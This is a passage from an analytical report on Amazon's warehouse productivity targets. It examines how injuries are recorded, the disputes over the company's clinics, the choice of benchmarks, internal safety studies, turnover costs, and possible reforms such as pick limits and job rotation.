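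The number of audits is itself a proxy for good coaching, but a supervisor can reach that number with brief, useless conversations. Audits can also look effective when they achieve nothing. Suppose a stower averages 250 units an hour, and luck alone determines whether a day is good (270) or bad (230). After a bad day, the next day's rate will be 20 higher on average, whether or not a supervisor audits the stower. One supervisor said her superiors blamed poor results on missing audits, and this pattern could easily convince them that they were right.

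Managers may also aim for a higher number than the one they give workers. In *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, Irizarry Aponte quotes a worker whose supervisors asked for 150 units an hour on the shipping dock. The worker claims to have seen internal messages in which managers called 250 the "new normal". This is one person's complaint, and New York State is still investigating the warehouse. Amazon says it complies with the law.

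### Games and contests

Many workstations have computer games in which workers advance by handling items faster. Leaderboards compare players on the same floor, in the same building and across the country. Apollo, the auditing program, requires supervisors to check that the games screen is on and not frozen. In Apollo, supervisors are also told that workers who use the games "see a 20% increase in productivity over time" compared with those who don't.

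That comparison does not show that the games make people faster, because fast workers may be more likely to enjoy a race. The cash bonus in the Fujian experiment raised output by only about 16 percent, so a 20 percent gain from a free game would be remarkable. Amazon could test whether the games raise output by turning them on at randomly chosen stations.

Some warehouses also hold speed contests. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee about prizes such as vending machine coins and "Bezos Bucks", fake money with the founder's face on it. One contest offered extra unpaid time off. In a "power hour", workers compete to handle the most items in 60 minutes. A worker can raise their count for that hour by working more slowly before and after it, without changing the day's total.

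These contests break the company's gift policy. One worker said their building had stopped holding them, but notices that workers posted online show that contests continued elsewhere in April and June 2024. Supervisors have a reason to ignore the policy, since a contest can raise output the same day, while a strained shoulder may not appear in the records until weeks later.

### When one kind of write-up stops

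Before the pandemic, write-ups for slow work were by far the most common kind of discipline in Amazon's warehouses. During the 2020 suspension, the Project Soteria team noticed that managers were issuing more write-ups for behavior, attendance and safety.

Managers may have been replacing one means of pressure with another. But social distancing gave workers new rules to break, and heavy hiring gave managers more people to write up. Attendance write-ups could also have risen once unlimited unpaid leave ended. Amazon could distinguish between these explanations by checking who received the additional write-ups. If they went mainly to slow workers, managers were probably still punishing slow work but citing other violations.

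In that case, the pause reduced the pressure on workers by less than the fall in speed write-ups suggests. An employer that abolishes one penalty therefore also has to track its use of the others.

### Who decides which minutes count

When a scanner records that work stopped, a manager decides whether the reason was good enough. The manager who issued the DuPont warning over restroom trips confirmed that the restroom was open and that no problem with the work had caused the gaps, then excused 14 of the employee's 48 idle minutes.

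If the manager had excused five more minutes, 29 would have remained instead of 34, just under the half hour at which Amazon says unknown idle time begins. Another manager could easily have done so, and the employee would have had no unknown idle time to explain. The official figure therefore depends on the manager's judgment as well as on the scanner.

Managers have to judge whether to excuse idle time, because software may not be able to distinguish a jammed conveyor from a long chat. But they have a reason to be strict when they are behind on the day's goals and lenient when they want to keep a good worker. The Senate HELP Committee does not say how often managers excuse idle time or whether they treat similar cases alike.

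Managers may also lack the information to judge fairly. Several workers said that while using an approved accommodation for an injury or disability, they had accumulated time off task that managers should have excused. Workers told the Committee that Amazon informs managers of an accommodation in a single email, and one worker had 18 managers in five years. A deaf worker had to stop working whenever he signed to someone. He said that human resources staff agreed he had a point but changed nothing, and that Amazon later dismissed him for violating its time policies.

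### How a sprain enters the statistics

Managers and clinic staff also make decisions that affect the injury rate. The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's rate with the standard federal formula:

recordable injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked.

The recordable case rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is how many hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 2 million working hours and 65 recordable cases has a rate of 6.5. If it leaves ten of those cases off its log, the rate falls to 5.5, even though the warehouse is no safer.

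Federal rules define first aid as a list of 14 kinds of treatment, including ice, heat and nonprescription medicines at ordinary strength, and this definition often determines whether a mild injury is recordable. The same sprained wrist can therefore be recorded in different ways, or not at all.

| What happens after the sprain | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Ice and an ordinary painkiller, then normal work | Not recordable |
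| First aid, and light duty only on the day of the injury | Not recordable |
| A prescription drug, then normal work | Recordable, without lost or restricted time |
| Light duty from the next day | Recordable, restricted duty |
| A day at home after the injury | Recordable, lost time |

A doctor can make an injury recordable by prescribing a drug or ordering lighter work, though the visit alone does not. A clinic that treats every sprain with ice will therefore record fewer injuries than one that refers people to doctors early, even if both see the same injuries.

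### The dispute over Amazon's clinics

Many Amazon warehouses have a first-aid clinic called AMCARE. The Senate HELP Committee alleges that these clinics delay outside treatment and may thereby keep injuries off the injury log. Slides from August 2022 advise staff on how to "prevent" referrals to a doctor on the day a worker reports an injury. But Amazon's written protocol instructs staff to tell workers that outside care is available at any time.

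Workers and a safety manager also described a "21-day rule", under which clinics waited three weeks before sending someone to a doctor. A man in Missouri who had twisted his leg said he went to the clinic every 90 minutes for two weeks to get ice. A scan after the 21 days showed a torn meniscus and two tears in a tendon.

The slides also give the share of cases that the clinic treats successfully without a doctor, a measure that could mislead. A high share is good if the injuries are minor, but the measure gives staff a reason to keep treating people who need more help. Another slide recommends light duty on the day of the injury, which by itself does not make the injury recordable. One safety specialist said staff had to do everything they could to keep workers away from doctors and keep injuries off the log. A clinic worker in Kentucky said managers reworded injury reports in Amazon's favor.

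Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, found some of the same problems at a Texas warehouse, where the clinic had seen workers ten or more times for the same injury in over a tenth of cases. OSHA's guidance treats repeated treatment of an injury as medical care rather than first aid. But the recording rule lists kinds of treatment, not numbers of visits, so an injury treated ten times with ice packs may still not be recorded in the log.

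The Texas warehouse classified only 7 percent of its 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable, and OSHA suspected that some were missing. By comparison, about a quarter of the injuries that Soteria counted in 2020 were recordable. At a warehouse in New York, OSHA found 11 unrecorded injuries from a month and a half. The Committee counted at least 20 Amazon sites with federal or state record-keeping violations since 2022.

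Amazon denies systematically underreporting injuries. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel said there was "zero truth" to the claim, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*. In the Associated Press's *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024), she acknowledged occasional clerical errors but said a six-month OSHA investigation had found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors".

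Amazon could have failed to record injuries at 20 sites without anyone ordering it. The number of sites is also hard to interpret without knowing how many inspectors checked, and since 2017 OSHA has been able to cite only violations from the previous six months. The large gap between total and recordable injuries is weak evidence of underreporting, because Amazon's internal total includes small cuts.

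In *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024), Irene Tung of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, points out that 95 percent of Amazon's recorded injuries involved missed days or a job transfer. She thinks milder injuries may be missing from the log. But an employer that readily offers light duty would also have a high percentage, because an injury that might otherwise need only a prescription then counts as restricted duty.

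The evidence that some clinics delayed care is strong, because inspectors and workers at several sites described it independently. The evidence that Amazon did this to lower its injury rate is weaker. Irizarry Aponte reports that workers at the Staten Island warehouse say they asked in June 2026 for the written evaluation of the warehouse's medical program and have not received it.

### Why lost-time injuries fell twice as fast

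Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2025, and its lost-time rate by 79 percent. The Senate HELP Committee puts the 2019 recordable rate at 9.0, so the 2025 rate should be about 5.5. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, about half of the recordable injuries in 2019 involved lost time. If the same was true of all its US warehouses, the lost-time rate would have fallen from about 4.5 to about 0.9.

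| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Other recordable | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| All recordable | 9.0 | 5.5 |

On this estimate, lost-time injuries account for the whole decline. Two explanations fit the table. Amazon may have prevented most of its serious injuries but hardly any of the milder ones. Alternatively, it may have prevented injuries of every kind and moved many of the remaining serious cases to light duty, where they replaced the milder injuries it had prevented.

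Moving a case from lost time to light duty cannot lower the recordable rate, because the injury stays on the log. The 39 percent fall must mean either that fewer injuries happened or that more injuries went unrecorded.

There is good evidence that Amazon came to rely much more on light duty. According to Fanger, NELP found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 workers at Amazon in 2023, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Light-duty injuries made up more than three quarters of Amazon's recordable injuries that year, compared with about a sixth in its robotic warehouses in 2018.

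Fanger describes a worker, Keith Williams, who was hit in the neck by a 45-pound box in August 2023. Williams said Amazon had him do administrative work on a computer for two and a half months instead of letting him recover at home. His symptoms worsened after he returned to normal work, and his doctor found that he had never fully recovered from a pinched nerve.

Light duty is legal and can be good for workers, who keep earning while they recover. But the more an employer uses it, the less its lost-time rate reflects how badly people are hurt.

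Robots may also have prevented serious injuries. But even if Amazon had converted every warehouse between 2019 and 2025, the 40 percent reduction that Burtch and colleagues found would explain only about half of the 79 percent drop. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that the company-wide figures do not separate robotic sites from the others.

In robotic warehouses, the lost-time rate fell by more than half between 2019 and 2020 alone, while light-duty injuries increased. The timing suggests a cause that acts faster than new equipment. More recently the pattern has reversed. In 2025 Amazon's US warehousing lost-time rate was flat but its recordable rate fell by 16 percent, so the latest improvement must come from fewer injuries of the kind that don't keep people at home.

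Some of the improvement is probably real. Amazon says that it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019 and that musculoskeletal disorders have fallen by 43 percent worldwide. Lost-time injuries have fallen further, and greater use of light duty probably explains much of the difference. Counts of fractures and operations would help show how much, because putting a worker on light duty doesn't change the surgery a torn tendon needs.

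### Compared with whom?

Amazon compares its warehouses with the official average for warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. The choice of comparison greatly affects the result for 2023, when Amazon's recordable rate was 6.5.

| Comparison group in 2023 | Injuries per 100 full-time workers | How much higher Amazon's rate was |
|---|---|---|
| Large warehouses, including Amazon's | 5.4 | 21% |
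| All warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 | 36% |
| Large warehouses, excluding Amazon's | 3.8 | 71% |

The Senate HELP Committee calculated from employers' filings that Amazon's injury rate was 31 percent above the average for all warehouses. It also found that the rate was nearly double the average for other companies' warehouses.

Amazon's injury rate looks best when compared with the average for large warehouses, because that average includes Amazon's own. Amazon employs 79 percent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its injuries largely determine the average. If Amazon's large warehouses had 8 injuries per 100 workers and everyone else's had 4, the average would be about 7.2. Amazon would then appear only 12 percent worse than average, even though its injury rate was twice that of other companies.

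The Committee also objects that only 40 percent of Amazon's warehouses have 1,000 employees or more. That argument is weaker because it counts buildings rather than people, and each large warehouse employs far more people than a smaller one. Size may affect how dangerous a warehouse is, so Amazon has a reason to compare warehouses of similar size. NELP's comparison does this without including Amazon in its own benchmark, and it is the fairest of the three. But the benchmark is small, since only 87 of the 255 large warehouses belonged to other companies.

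Amazon told Fanger that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors report injuries under different industry codes. If so, the benchmark omits some of their warehouses, which could be safer or more dangerous than the ones it includes. Competitors may also fail to report some injuries. Texas Public Radio's *Workplace amputations are on the rise* (2026) cites a 2018 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, which estimated that half of all severe accidents go unreported. Amazon would look worse by comparison than it is if other warehouses leave out a larger share of their injuries than Amazon does, and better if they leave out a smaller share.

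The choice of starting year also affects the size of the reported improvement. Amazon measures its progress from 2019, when its recordable rate was 24 percent higher than in 2017. The rate fell 39 percent from 2019 to 2025, but about 24 percent from 2017 to 2025.

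## Is the metric failing the company, or serving it at the workers' expense?

Amazon still ranks warehouse workers by speed, although its own analysts told it in 2020 that suspending discipline for slow work had helped reduce injuries. This may be a proxy failure, with the company mistakenly overlooking costs that its rates leave out. But a high rate may increase Amazon's profit while workers, their families and taxpayers bear the costs, which would make it a conflict of interests.

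The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Amazon is misjudging its own interest, better accounting should be enough to persuade it to change the rate system. If it profits from the system, better accounting will only confirm that, and Amazon will keep the system until someone changes what it has to pay or what the law allows.

A high injury rate fits both explanations, so other evidence has to tell them apart.

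| Evidence | If Amazon is mistaken | If Amazon profits at workers' expense |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for injuries and turnover | Mostly Amazon, and more than speed saves it | Mostly others, or Amazon pays less than speed saves it |
| What leaders do when they learn of the costs | Lower the targets | Keep the targets and look for remedies that don't slow the work |
| A trial of slower work | Profit rises | Profit falls, even if injuries fall too |

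### How Amazon's leaders answered Project Soteria

In 2020, the Soteria team recommended to senior leaders that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers over speed while the research continued. It apparently also recommended testing more generous time off at a few sites. The Senate HELP Committee reported that the leaders rejected both recommendations. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders preferred "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery.

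The same report describes the rejected idea as turning speed discipline "on/off", which may mean that the team wanted to compare results with and without it. If so, the leaders turned down an experiment that could have shown whether the discipline causes injuries.

The leaders did make one concession when Amazon resumed speed discipline in October. They adopted the team's August proposal that only the slowest three percent of workers, instead of five, be eligible for write-ups, though Amazon later went back to five percent. Amazon also seems to have considered cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, which the team expected to increase reported injuries by 25 percent. The Committee does not know whether Amazon did so.

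Amazon says Soteria's analysis was too preliminary, outdated and inaccurate to act on, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024). In Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*, spokesperson Kelly Nantel describes a normal process in which one team looked for a causal link and another reviewed its methods and findings and "determined they weren't valid".

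Some of the criticism of Soteria's statistics is fair, but it came too late to explain the decision. Core AI began its review in April 2022, more than a year and a half after the leaders had said no. The only reasons on record from 2020 are productivity and delivery. But that record is the Soteria team's summary, because Amazon did not give the Senate HELP Committee the leaders' messages. The team may have left out doubts the leaders had about the statistics.

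Core AI worked under a similar restriction two years later, when it recommended experiments that would reduce injuries "without substantially impairing productivity". Any employer would prefer a safety measure that doesn't reduce output, but Amazon's leaders evidently required safety measures to leave the pace of work alone, as we would expect if the company's interests conflicted with the workers'.

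### From 282 to 341 items an hour

The Soteria team's estimate that pickers could handle 341 items an hour at no added risk came after the leaders' reply. In mathematical terms, the team solved this problem:

maximize r, subject to I(r, x) ≤ I₀.

Here r is the number of items picked per hour, and x is the set of policies, such as staffing, leave and write-ups. I is the model's predicted likelihood of injury, and I₀ is the ceiling, which the team set at the existing level. The Senate HELP Committee could not tell whether the result, 341 items per hour, and the figure at the time, 282, were expected or actual rates.

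The higher pace required extra write-ups and unpaid leave, and filling every position required 26 percent more staff than Amazon's operating standard. The Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

In the model, extra staff and leave make the work safer, and the calculation uses all of that gain to raise the pace. The team could instead have used the model to estimate how far extra staff and leave would reduce injuries if the rate stayed at 282. That would have been closer to the leaders' request for fewer injuries without a loss of productivity. The calculation shows how far the team's work had moved toward speed, but it is weak evidence that the leaders wanted 341 items an hour.

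### What slower work would cost Amazon

Amazon might refuse to slow the work down even if it knew that speed caused injuries, because slower work would raise its labor costs. *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour* (Madan, 2026) puts average pay at nearly $24 an hour. At $24, 100 full-time workers cost roughly $4.8 million a year. If they work 10 percent slower, Amazon needs about 11 percent more hours to ship the same goods, which adds roughly $530,000 a year.

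Amazon's US warehouses had roughly 5.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2025. If the slower pace prevented a third of them, which would be a large effect, Amazon would be paying about $290,000 for each injury prevented. Even if the slower pace prevented all of them, Amazon would be paying nearly $100,000 for each. Some back injuries may cost an employer that much, but most sprains probably cost far less.

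Amazon also doesn't pay the full cost of an injury. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance covers medical treatment and typically about two-thirds of lost wages, and in return workers generally cannot sue their employer. The worker endures the pain and loses the rest of the wages. Insurance also spreads the cost of claims among employers, but this helps small companies more than very large ones, which usually pay for most of their own claims directly or through higher premiums.

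Amazon pays no compensation for an injury if nobody files a claim. The Senate HELP Committee alleges that Amazon's compensation process "appears designed" to make workers give up, but lists this among the matters that need further investigation. A worker who leaves with a damaged back and no successful claim may end up relying on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, or on federal disability benefits. It is unknown how much of the cost of injuries at Amazon falls on these programs.

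Workers also lose pay when they stay home to recover. The Los Angeles Times' *Pain, exhaustion rampant among Amazon warehouse workers, study says* (2023) reports that in a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion caused by the job. The researchers recruited respondents through advertisements on Meta's apps, and workers in pain may have been more likely to respond. Amazon objected that the survey's backers, which included a pro-labor group, had "an ulterior motive". Even a much lower share could still mean many days of lost pay.

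Fines add almost nothing to Amazon's costs. OSHA can impose at most a little over $16,000 for a serious violation. OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations over two years, according to the Senate HELP Committee. Amazon earns that much in a little over four minutes at its 2023 level of profit. An order to redesign jobs could cost far more than the fine that comes with it.

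### Turnover is a cost Amazon does pay

The rate system is most likely to be hurting Amazon itself through turnover, because the company has to recruit and train a replacement for each worker who leaves. A New York Times investigation found that even before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3 percent of its hourly staff each week, or roughly 150 percent a year.

The best comparison with other employers is in Del Rey's *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people*, an account of internal research from mid-2021.

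| Annual turnover | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 123% | 159% |
| Amazon in the Phoenix area | 128% | 205% |
| US transportation and warehousing | 46% | 59% |

A warehouse can have 150 percent turnover even if many of its workers stay. In a warehouse with 100 positions, 60 people might stay all year while the other 40 positions change hands almost four times. Amazon's pattern may be similar, since only one in three people it hired in 2021 stayed for 90 days, according to Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents* (2022).

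Dismissals for slow work account for very few of these departures. Amazon says it dismisses 0.06 percent of entry-level staff for this reason in a week, a fiftieth of the weekly loss the Times found, though the figures come from different years. The pace could still drive people to quit. Del Rey describes an internal survey of 31,000 former workers in which those who had soon found another employer rated Amazon significantly worse on the demands of the work. They also rated it worse on the length and timing of shifts, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

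An internal paper from January 2022 estimated that attrition cost Amazon $8 billion a year, which would equal almost a quarter of its 2021 profit. The estimate covers all levels of its worldwide consumer field operations, including managers, so only part of it comes from warehouse workers. Another document estimated that cutting attrition by 15 percent would save $726 million. But 15 percent of $8 billion is $1.2 billion, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the figures to Engadget, and said it sometimes rejects or corrects internal documents.

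If about a million people worked in these operations and turnover was 150 percent, $8 billion comes to about $5,000 per departure. Turnover in 100 positions would then cost $750,000 a year, more than the $530,000 that working 10 percent slower would cost. But the slower pace would have to prevent about 70 percent of departures to pay for itself through lower turnover alone, which seems unlikely because people also leave over pay, shifts and better jobs.

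### Why Amazon may have wanted turnover

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, saw advantages in workers leaving. David Niekerk, who built the company's warehouse human resources operation, said Bezos feared that a settled workforce would be a "march to mediocrity". A reporter on the Times investigation told Marketplace (2021) that some of the turnover was "by design". According to the extract in Shop Local's *NY Times*, hourly workers stopped getting automatic raises after three years, and Amazon offered bonuses to people who quit.

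High turnover can save a company money. Few workers stay long enough to earn seniority raises or organize a union, and the company can shrink its workforce without layoffs, as Amazon planned to do when it had too many staff in 2022. Some workers also leave before a strain becomes a chronic injury. The National Employment Law Project's *Amazon NJ Turnover Data Brief* (2022) argues that Amazon treats churn as normal and even desirable, regardless of the harm to workers and their communities. On this view, the $8 billion is partly the cost of a policy, and the estimate leaves out what Amazon gains from it.

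### Signs that Amazon misjudged its own interest

By 2021, some of Amazon's own staff thought the policy had gone too far. They predicted that if Amazon continued "business as usual", it would run out of people to hire in the United States by 2024. Their model had correctly identified 94 percent of the badly understaffed areas before Prime Day in June 2021, when the shortages contributed to late deliveries. A former manager in Phoenix told Del Rey that the company became so worried about losing people that it was "almost impossible to get fired". If he was right, Amazon relaxed its discipline there because it was short of workers, though Soteria's evidence on injuries had not led it to do so across the company.

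Amazon said the memo was one of many drafts it never used for decisions and did not reflect the actual situation (Mellor, 2022, *Amazon's warehouse problems?*). The predicted shortage did not stop Amazon from hiring. *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires as the rest of retail pulls* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the holidays, 20 percent more than the year before. But the forecast assumed that nothing would change, and Amazon has since raised pay. According to the memo, an extra $1.50 an hour would delay the shortage by three years.

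Raising pay may be a cheaper way to reduce turnover than slowing the work. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, studied an unnamed Fortune 500 company that introduced a $15 minimum wage, which raised pay more in some of its warehouses than in others. An extra dollar an hour halved departures, reduced absences by 18.6 percent and increased boxes moved per hour by 5.7 percent. That dollar was a 5.5 percent raise, so the wage cost per box hardly changed, and the company had fewer people to replace.

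If a dollar-an-hour raise had the same effect at Amazon, it would cost $200,000 a year for 100 workers and save about $375,000 in turnover costs. The effect could well be smaller, because Amazon already pays more than that company did and rivals could match the raise. In September 2026, Amazon announced raises for its US operations staff worth more than $1.5 billion. Madan, the Amazon executive in charge of operations, presents them as help with the cost of living, but they should also make workers easier to hire and keep.

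Emanuel and Harrington note that the company in the study also did not systematically track individual productivity, partly because it worried about hard-to-measure aspects of work quality. Its warehouses moved more boxes without ranking anyone. This shows that rankings aren't the only way to raise output, though not that Amazon could drop its rankings without losing output.

One of Amazon's trials suggests that safer work doesn't have to be slower. At a warehouse in Washington State in 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in another job. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour, then rose above its starting level. The trial covered only one building for about three months, so the result could be partly luck. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon made the program permanent, though the company says it uses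 some form of job rotation.

On balance, the evidence suggests that injuries reflect a conflict between Amazon's interests and its workers'. Amazon pays only part of the cost of injuries, slower work would be expensive, and its leaders kept the pace when they learned it might be causing harm. Turnover looks more like a mistake, because Amazon bears much of the cost and its own staff warned that the policy was unsustainable. But the company can correct that mistake by raising pay, without lowering its targets.

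The best argument that Amazon is also wrong about pace is that its leaders made these decisions with so little information. They rejected the test of more time off and dropped the trial of longer gaps between robots. They approved a small trial of enforced breaks for Project Elderwand, but it was meant to detect disruption to operations and was too small to measure any effect on injuries. A trial at a few sites would have cost little compared with $8 billion in attrition costs, and it could have measured quits and output as well as injuries.

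## Can better metrics, limits or laws repair a rate system?

Amazon has changed its rate system several times since 2020, mainly by adjusting how slow or idle a worker has to be before a manager steps in. Such changes are easy to make and protect some workers who have an unlucky shift, but everyone still has the same number of items to move. Redesigned jobs and limits on repetition go further because they change the physical work. Amazon tried both on a small scale, and it remains uncertain how many injuries they would prevent. Several states have also passed laws on warehouse quotas, which focus more on making sure workers know their targets than on limiting how high those targets are.

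### Softer targets

In June 2021 Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period. Averaging reduces the effect of random delays. Suppose a worker's idle time varies randomly along a bell curve, averaging 20 minutes per ten-hour shift and exceeding 30 minutes in about one shift in six. A manager who questions every shift above 30 minutes has about a 50 percent chance of questioning this worker at least once in a four-shift week. A manager who applies the same limit to the weekly average would question the worker in only about 2 percent of weeks. But averaging does not help a worker who needs 40 idle minutes every day for medical reasons, because that worker's average is also 40.

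Some managers were still disciplining workers over single shifts in December 2023, according to the discipline records that Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee. The DuPont worker's warning over restroom trips concerned one day, and another entry cites 97.68 minutes of unknown idle time on one day. Either the averaging never covered unknown idle time, or Amazon had stopped using the averaging, or these managers ignored it.

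Amazon also raised the point at which time off task begins, from five minutes without a scan to more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift. A worker with six eight-minute gaps in a shift would have accumulated time off task under the old rule but not under the new one. But loosening one measure doesn't protect workers if managers can discipline them over another, as the DuPont manager did over unknown idle time.

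Amazon temporarily lowered the threshold for speed write-ups from the slowest five percent of workers to the slowest three, but this probably did little by itself to reduce injuries. In a group of 100 workers, the change would spare two people a week from a write-up. Even if a write-up doubled a worker's risk of injury, as Soteria's figures would imply if the link were causal, sparing two people would reduce the group's injuries by only about 2 percent.

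Any larger benefit would have to come from the other 97 workers feeling safer, but they have little reason to feel safer under a relative threshold. If rank depended entirely on luck, a worker would have a 92 percent chance of landing in the bottom five percent at least once in 50 weeks. With a three percent threshold, the chance would still be 78 percent. In practice rank depends partly on skill, so the risk is much lower for fast workers and higher for slow ones.

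A more precise repair would adjust the target to the difficulty of the work. Amazon could allow the St. Louis packer 25 seconds a box plus 4 seconds an item, instead of 37 seconds for any box. She would then have 29 seconds for a box of one item and 105 seconds for a box of 20. Amazon could adjust for heat in the same way. A worker in Florida told the Senate HELP Committee that the company still expected 300 packages an hour in some of the hottest weather on record.

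Adjustments like these make the measure fairer without necessarily slowing the work. The same is true of adding a second measure, such as the error count, which slows the work only if it is weighted heavily enough.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

Project Elderwand, which Amazon began around 2021, proposed a limit on the number of picks per shift. The team studied pickers in robotic warehouses and calculated that a person could make between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift before the cumulative load on the lower back passed a recommended level. It proposed the top of that range as the limit, which comes to about 216 picks an hour with an hour of breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

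The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. The limit would also reduce an average worker's picks by 19.1 percent (458 of 2,398), so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to the number of picks.

But the same document says that each additional 100 items a shift raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. By that figure, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only 3 to 4 percent, about a fifth of the 19.1 percent reduction. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of injury.

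Another of the team's figures has a similar problem. The team put the average, 2,398, at 19.1 to 41.8 percent above the recommended range of 1,690 to 1,940, but it is about 24 percent above 1,940 and 42 percent above 1,690. The lower percentage comes from dividing the excess by the average, and the higher one from dividing it by the limit.

The disagreement over risk matters because a limit also changes how many people have to pick. If every picker went from 2,398 items a shift to 1,940, Amazon would need 24 percent more shifts to ship the same goods, and people can get hurt in the added shifts too.

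| Index, with the current average as 100 | Risk proportional to picks | Risk rises 0.7 to 0.9% per 100 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts needed for the same goods | 124 | 124 |
| Risk in each shift | 81 | 96 to 97 |
| Total injuries | 100 | 119 to 120 |

Under the team's optimistic assumption, the limit would make each picker safer but leave total injuries unchanged, because more people would share the same risk. Under its smaller estimate, total injuries would rise by almost a fifth.

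Neither result proves the limit was a bad idea. If damage builds up much faster above a certain load, an average would greatly understate the limit's benefit to people picking 3,000 items. The smaller estimate may also come from comparing different workers, which would give it the same weakness as Core AI's comparison of fast and slow workers.

The Elderwand team wanted to enforce the limit through Mind & Body Moments, which already showed workers a 30-second message every hour suggesting a stretch or a breathing exercise. The screen would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until they took a break. An average picker would reach the limit of 1,940 items after about seven and a quarter hours, so the breaks would have to total more than an hour and a half per shift.

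The existing 30-second breaks reduce an average picker's output by about 20 items a shift. Even if workers took every break, the team's own slope would predict a fall in risk of less than 0.2 percent, which is too small for any injury record to detect. Unsurprisingly, an internal document found no reduction in recordable musculoskeletal disorders from the program. By 2021 Amazon had approved the program for more than 450 sites in 12 countries.

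Amazon never adopted the limit. Its lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee in May 2024 that after a small trial the company "elected to pursue other means of reducing ergonomic risk". In October they cited testimony that the software could not enforce an upper limit because of how it sampled people's work. The trial's results are not public. The senior manager for ergonomics, who led Elderwand according to Amazon's lawyers, testified that he did not know whether the trial had taken place.

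The technical objection applies to the software, not the limit. Amazon's systems already count every pick, so the company could have moved people to another job once they reached 1,940 picks. The likely cost is a more convincing reason for Amazon's reluctance. At the average wage of $24 an hour, 24 percent more picking shifts would cost over $1.1 million a year for every 100 pickers.

### Changing the job

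Job rotation can reduce repetition without paying people to stand idle. Elderwand, an earlier research project at Amazon, had suggested a limit of about 1,900 picks a shift, but the team that designed the Washington State rotation trial instead limited picking to three quarters of a shift. For someone who picks 300 items an hour over a nine-hour working day, that reduces the total from 2,700 picks to 2,025, close to Elderwand's limit.

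Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half during the trial, although 675 fewer picks should reduce the risk by only 5 or 6 percent according to Elderwand's slope. Using different muscles for part of the day may help more than picking fewer items. The drop could also be due to luck. If there had been 12 such injuries before the trial and 6 during it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

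The pick rate recovered and ended above its starting level of 300 an hour, but this is also hard to interpret because the rate covers only the hours people spent picking. The warehouse's total output also depends on how much they did in their other job. Rested workers may pick faster, and if managers then raise the target, the workers lose some of the relief.

The Soteria team asked Amazon's leaders for support to offset the initial slowdown, and the company considered trials at eight more sites in 2022. Several workers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers applied rotation inconsistently, or rotated people only among the jobs with the most musculoskeletal disorders. One of them reported within a year that managers had begun to enforce rotation strictly. Rotating from one kind of heavy lifting to another gives the back no rest, so an employer could satisfy a rule that counts only job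 changes without providing that rest.

Better workstations reduce the strain of handling each item, so workers can protect their backs without slowing down. In 2023 an internal Amazon study recommended a trial of new packing stations, which the company forecast would reduce lower-back disorders by more than 60 percent. Bad job design can also cause injuries. Amazon created a position called Line Loader without consulting its ergonomics engineers. Line Loaders move packages of up to 50 pounds from carts to a conveyor, and the position led to 255 recordable musculoskeletal disorders in nine months.

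Amazon has also tried more training. After Core AI advised against spacing out the robots, it proposed holding short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for workers in their first six months. Amazon concluded from a trial that this reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. The meetings may help people who don't yet know how to lift. But a worker who had watched the training videos told the Senate HELP Committee that nobody could take as long over a box as the videos recommend, and more frequent meetings do not give workers more time.

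### A penalty or a limit

An employer can also build safety into the goal it sets for managers. It can use a weighted score, which rewards speed and subtracts points for each injury, or a limit, which rules out any pace that causes more than a set number of injuries.

In the invented warehouse below, a manager chooses among four work paces. Each pace's score is the number of items per hour minus a penalty for each yearly injury per 100 workers. In the busy season, each item counts double.

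| Items an hour | Injuries | Score, penalty of 10 | Score, penalty of 30 | Busy season, penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 4 | 200 | 120 | 360 |
| 280 | 5 | 230 | **130** | 410 |
| 320 | 7 | 250 | 110 | **430** |
| 360 | 10 | **260** | 60 | 420 |

With a penalty of 10, the most dangerous pace gets the best score. With a penalty of 30, a pace of 280 scores best, which is also the fastest pace that a limit of 5 injuries would allow. So in normal times, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a limit.

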